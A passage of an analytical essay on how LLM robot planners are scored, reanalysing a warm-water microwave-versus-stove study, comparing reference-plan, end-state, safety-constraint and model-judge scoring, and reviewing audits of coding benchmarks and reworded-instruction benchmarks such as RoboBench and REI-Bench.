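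Without retrieval, Gemini scored about 12 points lower on the microwave request and 36 points lower on the general one. Choosing the relevant objects in advance may help partly for the same reason as the word "microwave", by focusing the model on one way of heating the water. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on only four scores, each probably from a single plan.

Each result probably comes from a single run, judging by the fractions. If the researchers had averaged several runs, some results would almost certainly have fallen between the scores possible in one run. Scores of 3/17 and 4/17, for example, average 20.59%, but the table contains no such in-between values. Alternatively, they may have repeated each run and got the same score every time.

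Each score comes from one plan, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from luck. If a version of the planner gets past the sink half the time, whichever request it receives, then in one pair out of four the microwave plan will get past the sink and the general plan will not. That result would look the same as a harmful effect of the general wording.

### Where the plans went wrong

The two reference plans that Petruzzellis and colleagues print for the general goal make it possible to work out roughly which step each score corresponds to. Here they are in plain English:

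| Step | Microwave plan | Stove plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to the cup | Go to the pot |
| 2 | Pick up the cup | Pick up the pot |
| 3 | Go to the sink | Go to the sink |
| 4 | Put the cup in the sink | Put the pot in the sink |
| 5 | Turn on the tap | Turn on the tap |
| 6 | Turn off the tap | Turn off the tap |
| 7 | Go to the microwave | Pick up the pot |
| 8 | Open the microwave | Go to the burner |
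| 9 | Go to the sink | Put the pot on the burner |
| 10 | Pick up the cup | Turn on the burner |
| 11 | Go to the microwave | Turn off the burner |
| 12 | Put the cup in the microwave | Pick up the pot |
| 13 | Close the microwave | Go to the cup |
| 14 | Turn on the microwave | Pour the water into the cup |
| 15 | Turn off the microwave | Go to the countertop |
| 16 | Open the microwave | Put the pot on the countertop |
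| 17 | Pick up the cup | Go to the cup |
| 18 | | Pick up the cup |

What follows is inference, because it assumes the researchers scored each run against one of these plans or a very similar one. They print none of the failed plans.

A score of 3/17, which appears six times among the 24 scores, means that the robot carried the cup to the sink and then did something other than put it down there. A planner would get this score if it had the robot hold the cup under the tap, as a person would. That mistake would not be surprising, because in the earlier study Cornelio and Diab found that GPT-4 often planned for a robot with two arms, even when the prompt said it had one.

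Ten of the twelve plans for the general goal and eight of the twelve for the microwave request had their first error by step 6, when the robot should turn off the tap. These plans failed before the robot had heated anything, so their scores don't measure how well the model uses a stove or a microwave. None of Phi-3's plans for either request got past step 6 without an error.

This makes it harder to attribute the three large Gemini drops to the difficulty of choosing an appliance. In the versions without an outline, the microwave plans got through step 9 and the general plans only through step 3. The general plans apparently failed to put the cup in the sink, the same action in the same place whether or not the user names an appliance. The wording could still have affected the results, for example by changing which objects the model selected at the start. A general plan could also have failed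 at the sink by chance.

The denominators suggest which heating method each plan used. A score in 17ths probably came from a microwave plan, and one in 18ths from a stove plan or perhaps a plan that heats a kettle on the burner in the same way. If so, eight of the ten non-zero scores for the general goal came from microwave plans, the exceptions being Gemini's full system and Phi-3 without the validator. The two zeros could have come from either method.

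If this is right, the planners usually chose the microwave without being told to, yet in five of the eight cases they scored worse than planners that had been told, and in the other three they scored the same. The simplest explanation in the method-choice model, that the planners chose a harder appliance, then can't account for those five lower scores, but a lost hint or luck could. The general goal scored higher in only one pair, Phi-3 without the validator, which seems to have involved the stove.

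It also casts some doubt on the researchers' explanation, that the general goal is more ambiguous. Failing to put a cup in the sink doesn't look like a misreading of "warm water in a cup". The researchers also identified an intended method in each run clearly enough to write a reference plan for it. More open wording could make a model's planning worse without making it misunderstand the goal, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish whether this happened.

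### The full system's lost steps

Gemini's full system, the strongest planner in the study, dropped from 100% to 88.89%, which is the easiest result to misread. That score is 16/18, which is consistent with a stove plan that lacks only the last two steps, going to the cup and picking it up. The robot would still have poured the water and put the pot away, so the user would have warm water in a cup.

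Something similar seems to have happened with the microwave request. Gemini without retrieval scored 15/17, which fits a plan that heats the water but never reopens the microwave to take out the cup. Both plans would pass if the only test were whether a cup ended up holding warm water. By that standard, Gemini would have two successes on the microwave request and one on the general request, and Phi-3 would have none on either. The gap between Gemini's results on the two requests would then be a single plan, from the version without retrieval. Some plans may also have recovered after their first error, which plan correctness can't show.

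The full system's general plan scored better than its microwave plan on the other metrics. The length figures imply that the microwave plan had 55 steps and the general plan 32. The validator passed 19 of the 55 and 31 of the 32. Yet the microwave plan scored 100% for plan correctness and ran successfully in the simulator. The validator therefore seems to have rejected steps in a plan that worked, so a low share of approved steps doesn't necessarily mean a bad plan.

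Across all six versions, the validator approved 38.8% of Gemini's steps for the general goal and 38.3% for the microwave request. For Phi-3, the shares were 12.9% and 17.2%. The general goal therefore did not lower Gemini's average approval rate, though most individual versions did slightly or much worse with that goal and the full system did much better.

Plan length shows a more regular pattern. When lengths are converted back into steps, the general plan was longer in nine of the twelve pairs, the same length in two, and shorter in one. The most extreme case was Phi-3 without retrieval, where the plan grew from 69 steps to 155. Longer plans did not always score worse. Gemini with no help from the other parts wrote 10 steps for the microwave request, which can't be enough when the reference has 17, and 16 for the general request. Both plans scored 3/17.

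### Mistakes in the tables

Some of the printed figures need care. The table comparing the two requests gives Gemini's average plan correctness as 0.49 for the microwave request and 0.32 for the general one, and Phi-3's as 0.14 and 0.11. There are six versions of the planner, but these averages come out only if one divides the totals by seven. Possibly a spreadsheet included an extra row and treated it as zero. Dividing by six gives:

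| Model | Microwave request | General request | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 56.9% | 37.4% | 19.5 points |
| Phi-3 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 4.2 points |

The correction widens both gaps slightly. The averages for length and validated steps in the same table correctly divide by six. None of these averages is a success rate. They describe this particular set of planners, most of which have parts switched off on purpose, and would have been different if the researchers had tested one more or one fewer weak version.

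The length percentages are consistent with a 17-step reference plan for the microwave request and a 16-step one for the general request, although plan correctness for the general request uses 17 or 18 steps. The study's task list gives 16 steps for both requests, so one calculation may have used an older count. As a result, Gemini's plans without retrieval are listed as 159% too long for the microwave request and 175% too long for the general request, though both seem to have had 44 steps.

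An apparent mistake in the comparison table does not affect the comparison. The table's shares of validated steps for the microwave task appear in the full results under the heading for making coffee, so it looks as if someone copied the wrong column. Using the figures under the microwave heading instead would raise the task's average from 38.3% to 54.3% for Gemini and from 17.2% to 45.1% for Phi-3, and make the general goal look much worse.

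The figures fit the microwave plans, so that replacement would be wrong. Gemini's full system has a share of 34.55%, which is 19 steps out of 55, the length of its microwave plan. Its coffee plan had 12 steps, and no whole number of those gives 34.55%. The Phi-3 figures of 6.76% and 11.59% are 5 steps out of 74 and 8 out of 69, which match the lengths of its microwave plans and not its coffee plans of 29 and 24 steps. The headings in the full results are evidently misplaced, and the comparison table is right.

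### How much the comparison can support

The study had another open-ended task, "Set the table and serve a vegan meal". The researchers also wrote a new reference for this task after each run, and Gemini's full system scored 100% on it. It scored 57% on cooking an egg and a potato slice and 73% on making tomato and egg on toast, which both have specific goals and a fixed reference. Phi-3's full system scored 60% on the vegan meal, just above its average for all twelve tasks.

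These tasks differ in too many ways for a fair test of open-endedness. The weaker versions often did very badly on the meal, and Gemini without the validator and both models on their own scored zero. But the best planner in the study had no evident trouble with the study's most open-ended task. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that LLM planners struggle with open-ended goals, unless the reference plans written afterwards made high scores easier to get on that task.

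For the warm-water pair, one can ask how often chance alone would produce such a one-sided result. A sign test ignores the size of each difference and counts only its direction. Leaving out the three ties, the general goal scored lower in eight of nine pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur with probability

`p = 2 × (9 + 1) / 2^9 = 20/512 ≈ 0.04`

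There are nine ways for exactly eight of the nine pairs to go in a given direction and one way for all nine to do so, and the factor of 2 covers both directions. The result would count as statistically significant by the common 5% standard.

The test assumes that the nine pairs are independent, which they clearly aren't, since they come from two language models, one kitchen and one pair of requests. If Gemini happens to handle the phrase "using the microwave" well, that will help all six Gemini versions. Some of the versions are also near copies of each other. Gemini without an outline and Gemini with retrieval differ only in the validator, and they got identical scores on both requests. Counting these two as one pair leaves seven of eight pairs in the same direction and raises *p* to 0.07. Also treating the full system's missing last steps as a tie leaves six of seven, with *p* at about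 0.13.

A stricter analyst might count each language model as a single observation, since the versions built on one model share most of their strengths and weaknesses. That leaves two observations, both lower for the general goal. Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time, so *p* would be 0.5. Testing more models on warming water still wouldn't show whether the result holds for other tasks.

The study also cannot show whether leaving the method open hurts performance or the word "microwave" improves it, because no request names the stove or the kettle.

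In one simulated kitchen, two language models from 2024 tended to make their first recorded mistake earlier when the request left out "using the microwave", and most of those mistakes came at or before the sink. This tendency is worth following up, but it is weak evidence about general goals as a class. A better test would generate dozens of plans for each request, include requests that name the stove and the kettle, and have people score the plans without knowing which request produced them.

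## Scoring plans when many are correct

No single plan covers every way to reach a general goal, which is why Petruzzellis and colleagues wrote a new reference for each run. A scorer can make a false rejection, failing a plan that does what the user asked, or a false acceptance, passing a plan that doesn't. Loosening a test to avoid false rejections tends to produce more false acceptances.

Suppose a planner answers "Warm water in a cup" three times. One answer is the 17-step microwave plan from the warm-water study, and another is the 18-step stove plan. The remaining answer is the stove plan without step 11, "Turn off the burner". Call it the unsafe plan, since it produces a cup of warm water and leaves the stove on. Most people would accept the microwave plan and the stove plan and object to the unsafe plan. The main scoring methods would treat them like this, if each had to give a simple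 pass or fail:

| Scoring method | Microwave plan | Stove plan | Unsafe plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference plan (microwave) | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Fail |
| Best of two reference plans (microwave, stove) | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Dependency graph made from the microwave plan | Pass | Fail (wrong) | Fail |
| End-state check of the water only | Pass | Pass | Pass (wrong) |
| End-state check of the water and the burner | Pass | Pass | Fail |
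| Human judge | Pass | Pass | Fail, if the judge notices the burner |
| Model judge without a reference | Probably pass | Probably pass | Could go either way |

### Comparing steps with a reference plan

The simplest method is to write one correct plan in advance and compare the generated plan with it. The scorer can count the correct steps before the first error, as plan correctness does, or count matching steps wherever they occur. The stove plan differs from a microwave reference plan at step 1, so its plan correctness is zero. If matching steps count anywhere, it scores 5 out of 17: going to the cup, picking it up, going to the sink, turning the tap on, and turning it off.

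The unsafe plan gets the same scores because it lacks only the step of turning off the burner, and the microwave reference has no such step. The method rejects the unsafe plan only because it rejects every stove plan, so it can't distinguish a good one from a dangerous one.

Scoring against a single reference plan can distort a comparison between requests. In the invented example from planning theory, the planner succeeds 74% of the time on the general goal. A scorer with only a microwave reference would record 36%, because it would mark every stove and kettle plan wrong. The same scorer would correctly record 90% for the microwave request, so the measured gap between the two requests would be 54 points instead of 16.

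One remedy is to write several references and give each plan its highest score against any of them. In the example, adding a stove reference raises the recorded success from 36% to 60%, and also adding a kettle reference raises it to the true 74%. However, people have to think of every method beforehand, unless they write the references afterwards.

The unsafe plan now fails because it leaves the burner on, while the stove reference includes turning it off. Its score depends on how steps are counted. Plan correctness counts only the steps before the first error, which is at step 11, so the plan scores 10/18, or 56%. Counting matching steps anywhere in the plan gives 17/18, or 94%. A planner that regularly leaves the stove on could therefore have an excellent average score.

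Li and colleagues use another form of best-of-several scoring. In one of their tests, a model writes an outline of intermediate states, such as a wet cloth and then a clean fridge, with no actions. Software searches for action sequences that would carry out the outline and reports the highest score among them. This avoids penalizing outlines that leave the method open, but it also credits the model for work done by the search, since a high score means only that someone could turn the outline into a good plan.

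Often two plans use the same method in a different order. In the microwave plan, the robot could open the microwave before it fills the cup. A dependency graph deals with this by recording only the order that matters. Each action is a point in the graph, and an arrow from action *u* to action *v* means that *u* has to come first. A plan fits the graph if it contains all the actions and, for every arrow,

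`position of u in the plan < position of v in the plan`

The graph for the microwave plan needs an arrow from opening the microwave to putting the cup inside, but none between opening the microwave and turning on the tap. A graph for the stove plan would let the robot turn off the burner before or after putting down the pot.

Every action in the graph is still required, though. The microwave graph includes closing the microwave door, so a stove plan can't match it, whatever the order of its steps. An ordinary dependency graph can't represent "either the microwave or the stove", so a researcher needs a separate graph for each method, just as with reference plans.

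### Checking the result

A scorer can also judge a plan by its result rather than its steps. In LoTa-Bench, Choi and colleagues give each task an instruction, a starting state and a goal condition, such as a cupcake and an apple inside the fridge. The simulator carries out the plan, and software compares the final state with the goal condition. For one set of tasks, they report how often the planner met the whole condition. For the other, they report the average share of the condition's parts that it met.

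If the condition is that the cup contains hot water, the stove plan passes, and so would a kettle plan that nobody had thought of. The unsafe plan also passes, because the condition doesn't cover the burner.

The same check would pass a plan that uses the stove even when the request specifies the microwave. The two versions of the matched pair would then have identical tests. That would help show whether the original gap came from the reference plans, since they could not cause any gap that remained. But a planner could ignore the words "using the microwave" without lowering its score.

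End-state checks depend on the simulator and on how well the instruction's wording matches the goal condition. Choi and colleagues point out that their simulated kitchen treats any object as clean once it has been in water in the sink, so soap makes no difference. They also categorized 162 GPT-3 failures and attributed 19 to ambiguous or incorrect instructions, such as one where someone wrote "glass" for an object that the simulator calls a cup. In such cases the planner can do something sensible and still fail to meet the goal condition.

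Li and colleagues check separately whether a plan can run and whether it reaches the goal. This distinguishes a plan that stops at a closed microwave door from one that runs smoothly and makes coffee. Their goals are formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when. It allows "or", so one formula can accept several results, and it would be easy to add the burner:

```
water only:        has-water(cup) and hot(cup)
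water and burner:  has-water(cup) and hot(cup) and not on(burner)
```

The lower formula rejects the unsafe plan, in which the burner stays on from step 10. But under Li and colleagues' formal definition, a goal about the state of the world needs to be true only at some point during the run, so a robot that warmed the water safely and then turned the burner back on would pass. A rule like "never leave a lit burner unattended" must hold at every moment of the run. Temporal logic expresses such rules with a connective called "globally", which Li and colleagues had not yet implemented.

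Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2025), in *PARTNR*, a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks for a robot and a human partner, wrote a separate evaluation function for each instruction. One instruction is to put the toys in the toy box and then set the plants on the shelf next to each other. The room has two shelves, so the function has to accept either. It consists of three parts:

- The propositions list what must be true: each toy is in the box, each plant is on one of the two shelves, and the plants are next to each other.
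- The dependencies determine when to check a proposition. The function checks whether the plants are next to each other only while both are on a shelf.
- The constraints cover order and permanence. The toys have to go away before the plants, and everything must still be in place at the end.

The function receives every state of the simulator during the run, so it can check the order of events as well as the final result. It returns the percentage of propositions satisfied, a pass or fail, and an explanation of any failure.

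Writing these functions is difficult, even for a language model with examples. Chang and colleagues found that only 50% of the functions a model generated were correct. Accuracy rose to 92% when the model could see a similar function that people had already corrected. About 90% of the generated instructions were also sound, so 83% of tasks had both a sound instruction and a correct function. Human correction and filtering raised this to 98%. As part of the filtering, people attempted the tasks, and the researchers removed any task that nobody had completed in six tries. This should catch functions that reject good work, but it is less likely to catch those that accept bad work, because the people trying the tasks were presumably doing them properly.

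Chang and colleagues also measure "extraneous effort", the share of an agent's successful actions that did not bring the task closer to completion. Unless the function had a proposition about the burner, turning it off might count as extraneous, which would make the safe stove plan look slightly more wasteful than the unsafe one.

### Limits on side effects

*VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) gives household tasks separate success and safety goals. In one task, the robot has to make toast and put it on a plate. The success goal is that the bread is on the plate, and the safety goal is that the toaster is off.

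GPT-4.1-Mini, with a stronger model criticising its first attempt, had a success rate of 54% and a safety rate of 38% on 100 tasks in VirtualHome, although 30 of these were instructions the agent was not supposed to carry out. On the 39 tasks with an electrical hazard, where the robot may need to switch off or unplug an appliance, the rates were 64% and 46%. A scorer that checked only for the requested result, such as toast, would have missed many of the safety failures.

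A general goal needs a wider test of success and explicit limits on side effects. When the request names the microwave, a researcher can work out in advance what a microwave plan might leave undone. A request that leaves the method open also allows burners, kettles and pots of hot water, each of which can go wrong in different ways. An end-state check wide enough to accept all these methods does not by itself catch their side effects, whereas a reference plan at least includes turning off the appliance.

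Software engineers have a standard way to set such limits. The SWE-bench benchmark, which asks models to fix real bugs in published software, runs two sets of tests on each fix, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. The first set fails before the fix and should pass afterwards. The second set passes beforehand and should still pass, to check that the fix hasn't broken anything else. For the warm-water task, "the cup contains hot water" belongs in the first set and "the burner is off" in the second.

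Requiring everything except the water to stay as it was would be a mistake, because the microwave reference plan ends with the microwave door open and would fail. Sadhu and colleagues have a task whose safety goals include a closed cabinet. A similar rule for microwave doors would be reasonable, but someone has to decide on it.

Limits can also be unfair to the planner. The warm-water request doesn't mention the burner, and the planner can't see the test. Most people would say that a planner should turn off a stove without being told, but it's less clear that it should close the microwave. Scores also depend on what the planner is told. Sadhu and colleagues removed the safety guidelines from the prompt and retested GPT-4.1-Mini with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. On 50 tasks adapted from BEHAVIOR, its safety rate fell from 60% to 28% and its success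 rate from 60% to 44%. If only one of two matched requests comes with such guidelines, the difference in scores will reflect more than the openness of the goal.

### Judgement by people and by models

A person can judge whether a plan does what the user wanted by reading it or watching a robot carry it out. People can recognise a valid method that nobody anticipated, and they know requirements that the user may not state, such as turning off the stove. According to Choi and colleagues, most earlier studies of LLM planners relied on human evaluation, which is slow and expensive. These studies often used custom-built settings, which made them hard for other researchers to repeat.

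A tired human judge could also easily read the unsafe plan's 17 steps without noticing that one is missing, because every remaining step is sensible. Judges may be stricter about one plan than the other when comparing a stove plan with a microwave plan. Giving judges a checklist helps, as does hiding which request produced each plan and having a second person score the same plans.

A language model can judge plans faster, but simply asking it whether a plan is good has problems. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that control robots, combines the model's judgement with a dependency graph to make it more disciplined. The reference plans come from videos of real tasks, mostly performed by robots. Google's Gemini drafted the steps, and people corrected them and annotated the dependencies.

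The judge is a model that can take images as well as text. It receives the generated plan, the reference plan, the graph and a picture of the starting scene, and scores the plan in two ways:

1. It counts how many actions in the reference also occur in the generated plan. The skill, the object and any other details must match exactly.
2. It lists milestones from the reference plan, such as an open drawer or an apple on a plate. It then simulates the generated plan one action at a time, checking whether each action is possible and which milestones the plan reaches in an order that the graph allows.

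Each part gives a score out of 10, and the final score is the sum of these scores divided by 20. Luo and colleagues tested the method against human judgements and found a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. A simpler method, in which a model rates qualities such as how rational a plan is, reached 0.73.

The simulation makes the score sensitive to whether a plan would work, but the graph and milestones still come from one reference plan. A plan can reorder the reference's steps, but it may lose credit for using a different method. In the warm-water example, if the microwave plan is the reference, the stove plan matches 5 of 17 actions. It also reaches at most 5 of the 12 milestones in a reasonable list for the microwave plan: tap on, tap off, water in the cup, water hot and cup in hand. Its final score would be about 0.3, the same as the unsafe plan's.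 If the stove plan were the reference, the unsafe plan would score about 0.9.

These are hand calculations, and a lenient model might give the stove plan more credit than the rules allow. The comparison with human judgement can't rule out errors in the graph, because the human judges also worked from it. If the graph wrongly excluded the stove, judges who followed it would make the same mistake, and the correlation would remain high.

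Luo and colleagues also tested whether the choice of judge matters. Four models scored the same 200 plans, and on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.948 for matching actions and 0.854 for completing the plan. But these figures describe the reliability of the four judges' average. A standard formula converts them to the reliability of one judge:

`r_1 = r_4 / (4 − 3 × r_4)`

This gives about 0.82 for matching actions and 0.59 for completion, so a single judge's score is much less dependable for judging whether a plan achieves its purpose. Agreement on completion was slightly higher, at 0.900, with a simpler prompt that included scoring rules but no simulation.

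In another test, Luo and colleagues changed 10% of the actions in the reference plans for 30 tasks, and three models' scores fell by 1 to 9 points out of 100. Luo and colleagues say the method tolerates this much error, which seems fair. Replacing a microwave plan with a stove plan is a far bigger change, since 12 of the 17 reference actions no longer match.

Dropping the reference causes the opposite problem. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a study of automatically built benchmarks for coding agents, included some deliberately poor graders. One had the task description and the finished code but no reference solution, and another had only the agent's own account of its work. Both ranked the agents in the right order but scored nearly all of them between 0.90 and 1.00. A model judge without a reference might therefore accept both the stove plan and the unsafe plan, especially if the planner's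 summary was "The water is now warm".

### What audits of benchmarks have found

Audits of this kind are more common for software than for household plans. Software is a useful comparison because programmers can usually fix a bug in several ways, and an automatic test has to accept all of them.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs in which benchmarks had recorded that an agent failed a task on a website or in a desktop program. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task and the scorer had wrongly rejected the result. Another seven runs failed because the task was broken, as when an agent had to report the battery level of a machine with no battery data. Five remained unclear, and 122 were genuine failures.

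Checking the end state didn't always prevent false rejections. On OSWorld, whose checks examine the final state of a virtual computer, Dong and colleagues found valid solutions in 8 of 57 recorded failures. The checks accepted only one end state when others were also valid. On WorkArena, whose checks examine records in business software, Dong and colleagues found no valid solutions among 24 recorded failures. An end-state check can therefore reject a valid solution if its designers didn't anticipate the state it produces.

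The audit also shows how hard it is to judge runs. Two language models reviewed all 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74. People then reviewed those 74 and a sample of the rest.

The 10.7% error rate is the share of recorded failures that were scored wrongly, not the share of good work that benchmarks reject. If an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, all deservedly, and 10.7% of its 40 failures are scoring errors, the scorer has rejected about 4 of 64 good results, or 7%. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not measure how often the benchmarks accepted bad work.

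*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, reports a lower figure. Contributors and reviewers read the agents' runs and found that the grader had wrongly failed 9 of 168. Finding such errors took time and knowledge of physics.

The best-known audit concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Three software engineers had independently checked each candidate problem, precisely to remove tests that were too strict and descriptions that were too vague. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, which is 82 problems:

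- In 49, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution.
- In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention.
- The other seven had various other faults.

One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A correct bug fix will fail these tests if it doesn't include a function of that name. This is much like rejecting a plan that uses the stove because it never opens the microwave. In another problem, the tests cover three bugs, though the description covers only one. A comparable household task would ask for warm water but also test for a teabag that the request never mentioned.

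The 59.4% applies to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them, so it overstates the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were perfect, the 82 flawed ones would be 16% of the total. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, mentions an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34%). Some tests were too strict and others too lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main problem engineers chose most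 often was weak test coverage. The figure for the agents was 4.1%, so they may have been worse at noticing tests that accept incorrect solutions.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, puts more emphasis on false acceptances. It covers 100 randomly chosen problems and reports that lenient tests are the most common fault. In one problem, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one, so a program that still required an email address could pass.

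Datacurve, a company that makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure both kinds of error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it took 30 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge the results. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this result, and its judge could also have been wrong. But the difference is large and has a plausible explanation. Epoch AI notes that people wrote DeepSWE's tests by hand to check what a program visibly does, however it was built.

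### How scoring errors affect a comparison

Let *s* be a planner's true success rate, *f* the share of good plans that the scorer rejects, and *a* the share of bad plans that it accepts. Then

`recorded success = (1 − f) × s + a × (1 − s)`

With the error rates that Datacurve reported for SWE-Bench Pro, the planner that truly succeeds 90% of the time on the microwave request and 74% on the general request would score about 69% and 58%, shrinking the gap from 16 points to 11. A scorer that errs at the same rates on both requests shrinks a real difference but doesn't create one.

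The scorer's error rates may well differ between the two requests. Suppose the planner actually succeeds 90% of the time on both, and the scorer is perfect for the microwave request but has Datacurve's error rates for the general one. The scorer would record success rates of 90% and 69%, a gap of 21 points, even though the planner did equally well on both. Error rates for household plans could be higher or lower than those for software. But a scorer has more chances to overlook a good method when a request allows more of them, so false rejections are likely to be more common for general goals. A researcher can check this by having people rescore a sample of passes and failures for each request.

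Repeating each run would help with another source of error. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of agents that search scanned financial records, reports the share of all attempts that succeed, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts, and the share solved all three times. A planner with an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt would solve 99% of tasks at least once but only 51% all three times. A planner that always solves the same 80% of tasks would score 80% on all three measures. The average alone would not distinguish the first planner, which is unreliable, from the second, which can't do certain tasks.

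For the warm-water pair, detecting a true difference between 90% and 74% would take roughly 90 runs of each request, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Repeating the scoring also matters when a model is the judge. In *Benchmark Factory*, up to one verdict in six changed when the same model graded the same work again. Those changes had almost no effect on the overall variation in scores, presumably because they cancelled out over many tasks, which cannot happen with one plan per request.

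Researchers should also report which method each plan used. With enough runs, they could tell whether a planner scores lower on the general request because it chooses harder methods or because its microwave plans are worse. The starting kitchen should be the same for both requests, since a planner might choose the microwave mainly when the microwave is easy to use. Reporting false rejections by method would show whether the scorer wrongly rejects correct stove plans more often than correct microwave plans.

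## Experiments that reword the same household task

The warm-water comparison removed one phrase from one request. Two larger benchmarks reword many household requests while keeping the expected result the same, so each task has a clear version and at least one less clear one. They mostly remove the name of an object or the statement of the task, so they are a better test of whether a planner can infer what the user wants but hasn't said than of how it chooses between acceptable options, such as a stove and a microwave.

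### What the rewording removes

In RoboBench, Luo and colleagues pair explicit instructions with implicit ones. An explicit instruction names the action and its target, such as pouring liquid from a bottle into a cup. A language model then rewrites it as something a person might say in daily life, prompted not to name the target object or state the task. The pouring task becomes a remark that the empty cup on the table makes the speaker thirsty, followed by a request for help. Watering a plant becomes a comment about drooping leaves. The picture and the correct answer stay the same, but the planner must now work out what the speaker wants and find the right objects in the scene.

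*REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) usually states the task but hides the names of the objects. Its tasks come from ALFRED, a collection of household instructions for the AI2-THOR simulator. For example, "Put a heated potato in the sink" becomes "put a heated one in the sink", and an earlier conversation between the user and the robot shows that "one" refers to a potato. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes both the conversations and the rewordings.

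There are three levels of naming:

- At the explicit level, the request and the conversation both name the object.
- At the mixed level, the request loses the name, but the conversation keeps it.
- At the implicit level, the conversation loses the name too, except at the first mention.

The conversation also comes in three forms. The standard form contains everything the planner needs. The noised form adds a person or brand with a misleading name, such as "Tomato King". The short form has the same kind of noise and drops some of the phrases that identify the object. Combined with the three levels of naming, these forms make nine levels of difficulty. The dataset has 2,700 instructions, and Jiang and colleagues tested planners on a sample of 1,000 tasks.

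Most of the reworded requests in both benchmarks are meant to have a single result that the context makes clear. For example, "Put a heated one in the sink" is underspecified on its own, but a person would understand it after a conversation about baking a potato.

### How far the scores fell

All 18 models in the 2026 version of RoboBench scored lower on implicit instructions than on explicit ones. The table lists some of these models, with scores out of 100 for how well a plan matches the reference and completes the task.

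| Planner | Explicit | Implicit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.94 | 61.38 | −18.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.92 | 61.52 | −12.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.25 | 59.90 | −13.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.23 | 57.30 | −18.93 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.58 | 50.80 | −23.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.78 | 42.88 | −30.90 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 66.87 | 37.30 | −29.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.04 | 23.90 | −32.14 |
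| GPT-5.4 without pictures | 74.88 | 38.54 | −36.34 |
| Humans | 59.94 | 61.13 | +1.19 |

The average score across the 18 models fell from 66.9 to 44.3. Claude Opus 4.7 lost the fewest points, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, lost the most. MiMo-Embodied-7B's score also fell, even though it was trained specifically for robots.

The 12 commercial models scored similarly on the explicit instructions, between 71 and 80, but ranged from 43 to 62 on the implicit ones. Their ranking also changed, with Claude Opus 4.7 placing ninth on explicit instructions and first on implicit ones. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on implicit instructions, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by almost eight points.

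Jiang and colleagues tested 12 planners, built from small language models and four planning frameworks, and found the same tendency in all of them. The team chose small models because a robot may have to run its planner on its own hardware. The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed by three language models using SayCan, a framework in which the model picks one action at a time from those the robot can perform.

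| Model | Conversation | Explicit | Mixed | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Standard | 45.0 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| | Noised | 43.1 | 26.2 | 21.3 |
| | Short | 44.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | Standard | 46.9 | 30.1 | 22.1 |
| | Noised | 45.2 | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| | Short | 50.3 | 28.8 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | 27.0 | 19.8 | 14.7 |
| | Noised | 27.1 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| | Short | 29.5 | 17.4 | 12.1 |

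In the standard conversation, all three models lost about half of their successes between the explicit and implicit levels. Most of that loss came at the mixed level, where the request no longer named the object but the conversation still did. GPT-4o-mini lost 19.1 points at this level and only 1.6 more when the name also disappeared from most of the conversation. At the mixed level, the model failed to connect the word "potato" in the conversation with "the heated one".

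The misleading names and missing phrases mattered much less. Most of the differences between the forms of conversation are smaller than about four points, a gap that chance alone could produce if each figure covers all 1,000 tasks. LLaMA3.1-8B and DeepSeekMath-7B did best on explicit requests with the short conversation, perhaps because they had less text to process.

Jiang and colleagues report drops of 7.4% to 36.9%. These are evidently percentage points, because LLaMA3.1-8B's score fell from 46.9% to 22.1%, which is a drop of 24.8 points but a relative drop of 53%, well above the reported maximum. These drops can't be compared directly with RoboBench's, because one benchmark counts completed tasks and the other gives partial credit.

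### How much the explicit wording gives away

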